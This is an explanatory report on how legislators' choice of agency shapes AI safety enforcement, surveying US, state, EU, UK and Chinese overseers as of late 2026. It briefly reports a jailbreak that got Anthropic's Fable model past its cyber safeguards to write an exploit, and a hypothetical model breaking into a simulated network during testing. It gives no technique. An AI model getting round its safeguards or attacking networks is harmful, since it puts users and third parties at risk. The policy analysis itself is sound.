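# How the choice of overseeing agency shapes AI safety enforcement

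## What does choosing an agency for AI involve?

An overseeing agency for artificial intelligence (AI) checks the companies building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and acts on what it finds. It is usually a public body, but it can be a private one under public supervision. Legislators have also chosen overseers for banks, medicines and nuclear reactors. The United States has created special commissions for individual industries since at least 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the railroads.

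U.S. officials are still fighting over which agency should oversee AI. In June 2026, The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described three camps inside the Trump administration. The Commerce Department had been arranging tests with AI companies, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release, and a third group thought any regulation might cause the country to lose its lead. Writers on AI policy have often specified a regulator's powers without specifying which agency it should be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, discusses powers a supervisory authority might hold, from demanding information to revoking licenses. It calls the question of which agency should hold them very important but leaves it to a footnote.

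### From statute to enforcement

Legislators pass a statute that tells companies what they must do, names a responsible body and lists its powers, but they seldom settle the details. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI policy in seven countries and the European Union, points out that a statute can create a duty and leave later rules to specify how it works. The agency writes rules and guidance, interprets vague phrases, collects information and sends inspectors. When it finds a breach, it chooses among a phone call, a warning, a fine and keeping the product off the market. Agencies have wide discretion in all of this, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015), a survey for the University of Pennsylvania's program on regulation.

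A hypothetical case illustrates this discretion. Suppose a law requires developers to test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities and report the results before release. The overseeing agency may demand records, inspect, impose fines, and postpone a release if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious risk to the public. A developer plans to release a model next Monday. In one test, the model broke into a simulated company network in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15 percent, which is above the 10 percent warning line in the developer's own safety plan. But the engineers think that in two of those three, a setup mistake left a password where the model could read it. Without those two attempts, the rate is 1 in 18, or under 6 percent. The engineers don't have time to repeat the test properly, so they report all of this and wait for the agency to respond.

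Two different agencies could receive the same report under the same statute. One, a hypothetical Trade Office, belongs to a department that mostly helps domestic companies sell abroad. The official who opens the file knows the engineers, calls them and finds their explanation plausible. He does not think one success in 18 gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. The developer releases the model on Monday and promises to repeat the test within a month.

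The other agency, which we can call the Safety Inspectorate, grew out of a body that investigates industrial accidents. Its official begins by asking what happens if the engineers are wrong. She regards the reported figure of 15 percent as reasonable grounds until somebody repeats the test, so she postpones the release and sends two inspectors to read the logs, which takes three weeks.

Both officials acted within the law, and neither could have looked up the right answer. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment." So ambiguous results will probably be common, and much of AI safety enforcement will depend on judgment calls like these.

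The case gives both agencies identical powers, but real proposals differ in the powers they would grant. As the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one. Under OpenAI's version, the Inspectorate's official could not stop Monday's release, whatever her concerns.

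### What sets one agency apart from another

The Trade Office and the Safety Inspectorate have the same mandate, the duties and powers that a law or order gives an agency. They differ in mission, which is what an agency's staff see as their main job. The political scientist James Q. Wilson (2000) argued in *Bureaucracy* that formal goals are only part of what drives an agency, along with the situations its staff meet, their beliefs and experience, pressure from interest groups and the agency's culture. He also doubted that anyone could install a new mission by decree. *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, an essay on his work in The Regulatory Review, describes him as a fierce critic of the idea that leaders or reformers can choose and discard what an agency does. If he was right, an existing agency that legislators put in charge of AI will bring its old habits to the work.

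Agencies also differ in clientele, the groups they deal with daily and rely on for information, money or political support. The Trade Office, for example, deals with exporters. The number of clients may matter as much as their type. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US securities brokers, oversees more than 3,200 firms, while a similar body for AI might begin with a handful. An agency that oversees thousands of firms can risk a dispute with one of them more easily than an agency that oversees five, especially if those five employ most of the people who understand the technology.

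Three labels sort agencies roughly by their work:

- A promotional agency's main job is to help an industry grow.
- A protective agency's main job is to shield the public from an industry's harms.
- A mixed-purpose agency regulates an industry and does other major work too, such as promoting the industry or collecting revenue from it.

Once the Trade Office takes on AI safety, it becomes a mixed-purpose agency, though it isn't always clear which agencies fit that description. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the authorities that enforce the European Union's AI Act will also run a "sandbox," where companies try out systems under supervision, and a service desk that helps companies comply. Few people would call the service desk industrial promotion, but it brings officials into friendly daily contact with the companies they inspect.

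The legislature and the chief executive set every agency's duties, budget and leadership, but the agency normally knows far more about its field than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) traces this problem through administrative law. In the United States, the president recently gained more control over agencies through *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal at will. The president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar commissions at will too, except those of the Federal Reserve, according to the Congressional Research Service in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress can still create agencies, break them up, take back their powers and refuse to confirm their leaders.

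When an agency goes easy on an industry, people often call it capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. The Trade Office's decision suited the developer, but one decision doesn't establish a pattern, and the official may simply have believed the engineers. A whole department can also favor industry because of its mission, without any company having pushed it. To show capture, Carpenter and Moss require an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused the shift. They think observers diagnose capture far too readily. They call capture weak if the public is still better off than with no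 regulation, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the policy and the agency. They also accept that other interests, such as labor unions, can sway a regulator.

### Measuring how strict an agency is

Stringency is how demanding an agency is in practice. Carrigan and Harrington borrow a definition from the political scientist Robert Kagan, who calls rules stringent when they require "significant, costly, or controversial" changes in behavior. They extend the idea to enforcement. Researchers can't observe stringency directly, so they count things that should accompany it.

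Rules are the easiest to count and perhaps the least informative, since the Trade Office could publish forty pages of guidance asking developers to do what they already do. Inspections seem more informative, but their thoroughness varies enormously. Eric Helland's study of US water pollution enforcement, cited by Carrigan and Harrington, found that inspections within a single program ranged from cursory visits not meant to detect violations to costly ones in which inspectors examined equipment and took samples. If the Trade Office recorded its phone call as an inspection, the call would count the same as the Inspectorate's three-week review of logs.

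Refusal counts mislead in another way. If the postponed release frightened other developers into repeating doubtful tests before they file, the Inspectorate would have nothing to refuse the next year, and its record would look as relaxed as the Trade Office's.

How well a penalty deters violations depends on the odds of getting caught. An agency that catches one in ten violators and fines them $10 million each costs a violator $1 million on average. An agency that catches half and fines them $3 million each costs a violator $1.5 million on average, so it deters more despite the smaller fine. Gmeiner and Gmeiner found in *Regulation enforcement* that when penalties for safety violations at US mines rose between 2004 and 2009, mines did not become safer if inspectors came no more often than before.

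Review times are ambiguous as well, because three weeks can mean three weeks of work or three weeks in a queue.

Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, describe four further problems with comparing agencies. Rules have many dimensions, so no single number captures them. Strict enforcement often accompanies serious harm because the harm prompted the inspections. An agency whose firms do riskier work will look harsher than one whose firms do safer work. Older plants are often treated more leniently than new ones, and AI models already on the market might be too.

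Counting enforcement actions can also distort enforcement. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidance for inspectorates, warns that judging them by inspections, violations or sanctions gives them a reason to want poor compliance, because it brings them more work. It recommends judging them by how much they reduce harm, but acknowledges that such results are slow to appear and hard to attribute. This is even harder for rare catastrophes, since ten years without one could be due to good regulation or luck. The strongest evidence would come from two agencies handling the same case under the same law, but governments almost never arrange this. The closest thing in practice is a duty that moves from one agency to another while the law stays the same.

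### An agency can also be too strict

If the engineers were right about the password, the Inspectorate kept a harmless and perhaps very useful model from its users for three weeks. If they were wrong, the Trade Office released a capable hacking tool. Officials have reason to fear the second mistake more, because its victims can be found and photographed. Wilson's standard example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to *Competency in Administration* in Law & Liberty, he described the agency as reluctant to approve drugs that might have dangerous side effects and bring public denunciation. Most patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug never learn of it.

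Inspections often work. In one study that Carrigan and Harrington report, each inspection of US pulp and paper mills cut the average discharge of pollutants by 20 percent. But they add that researchers have not identified an ideal level of stringency, and that penalties can be high enough to deter conduct that does more good than harm. The same agency's fines can be both too low and too high. A 1987 analysis found that US Coast Guard fines were too low to prevent large oil spills, because the law capped them at $5,000, and too high for small ones. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues, who favor regulation, worry that a heavy-handed version would burden research on making the models safe. The OECD advises inspectorates to aim for the highest possible compliance rather than try to find and punish every violation. An agency that followed this advice well might appear lenient in enforcement statistics.

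### Four kinds of home

Governments can put the duty in an existing department, a new agency, a supervised industry body or a state-level body.

Placing AI oversight in an existing department is quick and cheap because the department already has lawyers, offices and legal powers. However, the *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, describes the risk that the department will shape its AI office to fit the mandates it already has. A new agency avoids this risk and gathers expertise in one place, but it costs the most and takes longer to set up. The memo also considers a White House unit, which could coordinate other agencies but could not regulate.

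A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists the main features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervisor that can direct or veto what the body does. Legislators who create an SRO still have to choose an agency to supervise it.

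State-level bodies matter most where the national government has not legislated. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and many of the binding rules come from state law, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. These rules can change quickly. Colorado, for example, passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026.

### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that an agency's mission, staff and clientele predict how strictly it will later enforce safety rules. If so, a well-informed observer could have forecast both decisions in the invented case before the developer filed its report, and legislators who choose an agency to oversee AI are also deciding much of how strictly the rules will be enforced.

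The rival claim is that enforcement depends on the statute, the budget and whoever holds power, whichever agency is responsible. The claim about budgets is plausible. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that enforcement of the EU's AI Act ultimately depends on the staff and skill of the authorities behind it. A German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body. Nguyen and colleagues hold that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part," and that funding, guaranteed access to models, talent and sound measurement will decide whether a regulator works. On politics, Thomas expects the supervisor's posture to "track the party in power" wherever the supervisor is housed.

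A recent episode gives the rival some support. In mid-2026 the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, one of the harshest actions any government had taken against an AI developer. The order formally came from the Commerce Department, which traditionally promotes industry. But it resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and the department's own AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had little part in it. This was a single improvised episode, though, and the government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations, so it is weak evidence of how officials handle routine cases.

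Thomas holds some of both views. He says the party in power sets the posture, but he also warns that the Energy Department would see every AI question through an energy lens and that Commerce leans toward industry. The two views still predict different things. If an agency's character matters, agencies under the same law and government should differ in lasting ways, and the Inspectorate should stay stricter than the Trade Office after an election. If the rival view is right, moving a duty without changing the law, funding or leaders should change little, and enforcement should swing with each new government.

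It is hard to test whether an agency's character affects how strictly it enforces AI safety rules, because politicians know what agencies are like when they choose one. A legislature that wants lenient enforcement will tend to choose a lenient agency, and also to write a weak statute and provide a small budget. The agency's character would then be correlated with lenient enforcement even if it had no effect.

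## Who oversees frontier AI today?

The United States has no single overseer of frontier AI. The federal center that tests the models cannot compel a developer to do anything, and the department that forced two models off the market in June 2026 used export law to do it. Several states have passed laws covering frontier developers. The European Union, Britain and China each assign oversight differently from the United States and from one another.

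### From Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, so it has little experience punishing firms. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements that gave the institute's staff access to new models before release. The institute could not demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and Congress has not given it those powers since.

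In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented it as the industry's main point of contact in government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. On September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

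This history is some evidence against the idea that an agency's place in government determines its character. The institute stayed in the same laboratory agency and department, yet its stated purpose changed within months of a new president taking office. But it was less than two years old and had no statute of its own. An older agency with established habits and legal duties might have changed less.

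CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

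OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may want a friendly tester, but it could equally want a competent one, which would be sensible given what happened to Anthropic in June. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also urged the administration to give CAISI the budget and expertise to keep pace with frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

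The center's reporting line has also moved, at least in practice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with Commerce.

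In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being close to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could happen, and in either case it would now be risky to predict the center's behavior from its place in the Commerce Department.

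### How Commerce took two models offline

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government codes, sets the classified threshold for cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert can catch errors.

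A week later Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a 24-hour scramble that ended on Friday, June 12, with a letter from Lutnick.

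The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a license before any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

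The administration and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything that led to the export controls. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously. Other sources in the article described the release as the first test case for the June 2 order, although that order was voluntary. They also said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to pull Fable within 90 minutes.

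Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account of the jailbreak, in which the technique led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government forced a product off the market over something anyone could do with other tools. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and Rasser notes that it remains unclear whether any third party checked Amazon's claims.

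The order's legal basis was also shaky. In the letter, Lutnick cited export rules on products that might reach foreign military intelligence and did not mention the jailbreak. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, argued that using a model through a chat window is not an export, and that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products." Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down.

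The government relented without a court ruling. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, joint research teams and computing power for its tests.

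The Commerce Department contains agencies with very different jobs, which helps explain why it took so harsh a step. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The bureau exists to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and it behaved more like the Safety Inspectorate in the invented case than like the Trade Office. Anyone using an agency's character to predict how strict it will be needs to look at the bureau that will do the work, because the department's reputation can mislead.

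The bureau's powers also shaped the remedy. An export license controls who receives a product, so the order depended on users' nationality, even though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. An agency with the power to order a repair by a set date could have dealt with the flaw with far less disruption to users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had not followed a transparent, technically grounded statutory process.

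Politics explains the episode at least as well as the agency's mission does. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California later called the designation "unlawful retaliation". A divided appeals panel in Washington then sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Nobody outside the government can tell whether Commerce would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

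### The White House accord and its task force

The administration's next large step was a much softer, voluntary accord, which Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed on September 29. It provides for internal and external safety reviews. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

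A few days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon research chief who had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive a liar during the supply chain dispute. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a study of cybersecurity and biosecurity risks and of the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has also told developers to report incidents.

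In December the task force met the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and agreed dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
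- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As of November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance. A company that missed a deadline would break no law, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which has been more than a trivial risk since June.

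The NSA's role is harder to see from outside. Its threshold for the June 2 order is classified, and in September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the review framework. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Both firms had told the government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, they described tighter access to the findings but announced no pause, so it is unclear how far they agreed to the request, if the NSA made it as reported. The NSA would have had its own reasons to ask, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

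### New York, California and Illinois

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law assigns their oversight to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

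A financial regulator is a surprising choice to oversee AI, and it was not the first. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The new office came out of changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing the bill that December. The department was probably chosen because it already had much of what the job requires. It has licensed cryptocurrency firms since 2015, and its 2017 cybersecurity rule, like the AI law, requires firms to report incidents within 72 hours. It has also taken action against a large bank, winning a $340 million settlement from Standard Chartered in 2012.

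The same negotiation cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Because New York got a more practiced enforcer and weaker penalties at the same time, it will be hard to tell which was responsible if enforcement turns out to be mild.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, splits oversight between two offices. Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can sue developers that break the law for up to $1 million per violation. Neither office depends on AI companies for money or political support. However, the Office of Emergency Services had never regulated software developers before, so it may struggle to recognize a worrying report.

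Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Private auditors will do much of the daily checking there.

### The EU's AI Office and the national authorities

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024 inside the department responsible for digital policy. The office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. Since August 2026 it has had the strongest explicit powers of any body described here outside China. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide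 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The office is also clearly a mixed-purpose agency. Its staff are supposed to support European AI research and help companies adopt the technology, and the same department runs programs to build up Europe's AI industry. But the largest frontier developers are mostly American, so officials who want European firms to prosper may feel little temptation to go easy on them, and might even be tempted to be stricter. The office's main product for frontier developers so far is a code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with input from the companies and others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

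National authorities enforce most of the rest of the AI Act, which covers uses of AI such as hiring software. They have little direct authority over frontier models, but governments have chosen very different agencies to enforce the same law. Spain created a new agency. Germany's draft law gives the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy and railways. Italy put one agency in charge of promoting AI and approving the bodies that certify it, and gave inspections and penalties to its national cybersecurity agency. In a few years, comparing these countries could be close to a natural experiment on how the choice of agency affects enforcement, although they also differ in budgets and in how strictly they regulate generally.

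### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in the country. Like its American counterpart, the institute began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it in February 2025 as it shifted emphasis towards national security and crime. The institute cannot compel developers to do anything. Its budget is about $80 million a year, if CAISI's $10 million is an eighth of it.

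That money seems to have bought the institute considerable access. According to Anthropic's June 12 statement, the institute was among the bodies that spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact with both governments' testers during critical phases. This closeness helps testers find flaws but also makes them dependent on the companies' goodwill. The institute continues to publish reports, including one in December 2025 on trends across two years of testing.

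The American and British AI safety institutes started within days of each other, with nearly the same job and no power to compel companies to cooperate. Three years later, the British institute is much better funded and more stable. Both belong to similar departments that court the industry, so money and political backing probably explain most of the gap.

### China's Cyberspace Administration

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has controlled online content since before chatbots existed. It shares its staff and leadership with a Communist Party commission and answers to the party's top leaders. In 2023 it and six other bodies issued rules for generative AI, requiring companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could shape opinion. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. It can therefore block a model's public launch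 in China, while no American agency has a general power to block launches in the United States.

The CAC's checks on AI reflect its older job. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a 2024 technical standard, lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values." Developers must test a model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. Few Western AI rules limit excessive strictness in this way. A separate framework, published later in 2024 by a committee under the CAC, gives more attention to dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, but companies need not follow it.

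The CAC is thus very strict about speech and much less strict about the risks that American and British testers study most. This fits the claim that an agency carries its old mission into new work. But China's leaders care a great deal about online speech and may have picked the CAC for that reason.

### The overseers compared

The table describes the main bodies as of early December 2026.

| Body | Home and reporting line | Main job | Power over frontier developers | Record so far |
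|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in Commerce; informally the White House | Testing and standards, on $10 million a year | None; access is voluntary | Tested models and safeguards; stopped publishing reports in 2026 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | Commerce | Export control | Licenses, with criminal and civil penalties; use on hosted models is disputed | Forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 |
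| NSA (US) | Defense Department | Signals intelligence and codes | Sets the threshold for a voluntary review | Classified threshold; reported request to pause cryptography research |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | White House; the intelligence director chairs it | Coordinating AI policy | None of its own | Agreed deadlines for the voluntary accord |
| Financial Services office (New York) | State financial regulator | Supervising banks and insurers | Registration, safety frameworks and incident reports, from January 2027 | Opened registration |
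| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California) | State government | Disaster response; law enforcement | Incident reports; lawsuits for up to $1 million per violation | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Independent auditors (Illinois) | Private firms, under state law | Auditing | Annual audits from 2028 | Not yet started |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act and supporting European AI | Documents, evaluations, market withdrawal, fines up to 3 percent of turnover | Code of practice; full powers since August 2026 |
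| AI Security Institute (UK) | Science and technology department | Research and testing, on about $80 million a year | None; access is voluntary | Tests models before release and publishes findings |
| CAC (China) | Communist Party and state leadership | Control of online content | Approval before public launch | Registered 302 services by the end of 2024 |

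## Does the first choice of agency last?

Since the late 1980s, several political scientists, economists and lawyers have argued that an agency's structure usually lasts, and that legislators choose it for this reason. The US AI testing center has been less stable, with three names in three years and a stated purpose that changed soon after a new president took office. If every agency were that easy to remake, it would hardly matter which one legislators chose to oversee AI.

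### Why legislators try to bind their successors

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explained why legislators often fail to correct an agency after it goes wrong. Their diagrams use two dimensions, but one is enough to show the idea. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 100, the House wants a safety rule at 80, the Senate at 60 and the president at 40. The existing rule stands at 10, which all three think too weak, so they compromise on a law at 55.

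The agency then enforces the law as if it required 45. The House and Senate want to go back to 55, but the president likes 45 better and vetoes the correction. If the agency had gone as low as 30, all three would want a stricter rule. But the president would accept nothing above 50, because 50 is as far from his preferred 40 as 30 is. Either way, the original bargain at 55 is gone. (McCubbins and colleagues set aside the chance that Congress overrides the veto.)

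So legislators have a reason to limit the agency before it acts. If they know exactly what they want, they can write it into the statute. Often they don't know, because the facts are uncertain or keep changing. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in a 1987 article that legislators then use procedures to guide the agency without having to watch it. In a 1989 article, they described how legislators can "stack the deck" in favor of the groups they want to help. Legislators can give the agency enough money to do its own research, so that it relies less on information from industry, or pay for poorly organized groups to take part in its proceedings.

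Legislators can also decide who has to prove what. McCubbins and colleagues contrast drugs, which a company had to prove safe before selling them, with chemicals, which the government had to prove dangerous before stopping their sale. In the invented case of the model that broke into a simulated network, the Trade Office let Monday's release go ahead because the evidence of danger seemed weak. If the law had required the developer to prove the model safe, even a friendly official would have found it much harder to accept one success in 18 attempts and a promise to repeat the test.

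Procedures that slow an agency down serve a political purpose too. An agency that must announce a proposed rule, invite comments and publish its evidence cannot surprise Congress with a finished change, because the groups that would lose have time to complain while the old policy is still in force. If those groups later want something different, McCubbins and colleagues expect the agency to adjust to their wishes on "autopilot," without a new law.

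The weakest premise is that procedures help the groups legislators meant them to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this on a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays doctors. When the agency in charge published its plans and took comments, it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the doctors the new system was supposed to benefit. Anyone can comment, and people who are about to lose money have a strong reason to write a good comment.

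The main historical example in the 1989 article is also mixed evidence. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970 and gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fairly loose procedures. Courts then read the law as requiring regulators to keep clean air from getting much worse, which the coalition behind the law had arguably not expected. Congress could not agree to undo this, and in 1977 it tightened the agency's procedures instead. This supports the claim that a shift in policy is hard to reverse, but the shift happened because the 1970 coalition had failed to protect its bargain.

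### Designing an agency with its opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe published a gloomier account in 1989. Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary of his chapter by graduate students, quotes his view that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective." He argues that the interest group that wins the fight over a new law knows its opponents may hold power in a few years, so it asks for detailed legal requirements, professional staff, few political appointees and a safe location in the government. These protect the agency but also make it rigid.

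The losing side usually has to agree to something too, so it gets a say in the agency's design. It asks for appeal rights, opportunities for delay and evidence requirements, which all slow the agency. Presidents, who want a government they can direct, later add controls of their own. Moe thought the initial choices normally lasted far longer and mattered far more than later ones.

One of Moe's examples was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces. He blamed business for its fragmented design. The 1970 law put rules and inspections in the Labor Department, research in a separate institute and appeals in an independent commission. New York's AI law came out of a similar bargain, which gave its supporters an experienced enforcer but cut the maximum fine for a developer's first violation to a tenth of the original amount.

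Moe assumed that interest groups can predict the effects of an agency's structure. That was reasonable for workplace safety, because unions and manufacturers had decades of experience with labor inspectors. It is less reasonable for AI. Few people who lobbied over export controls in 2018, when Congress last rewrote the law, can have expected the Commerce Department to use them to take a chatbot offline.

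In 1992, the law professor Jonathan Macey added another design choice, whether an agency should regulate one industry or many. A single-industry agency hears mainly from the companies it regulates and would lose much of its work if they failed. When an agency regulates many industries, companies want conflicting things from it, and it can disappoint one of them without losing all its support. Legislators can therefore tilt years of later decisions toward an industry by giving it its own regulator, without writing any favorable rules. Such choices can be hard to undo. US futures markets have had their own regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, since 1974, and several proposals to merge it with the Securities and Exchange Commission failed in the following decades.

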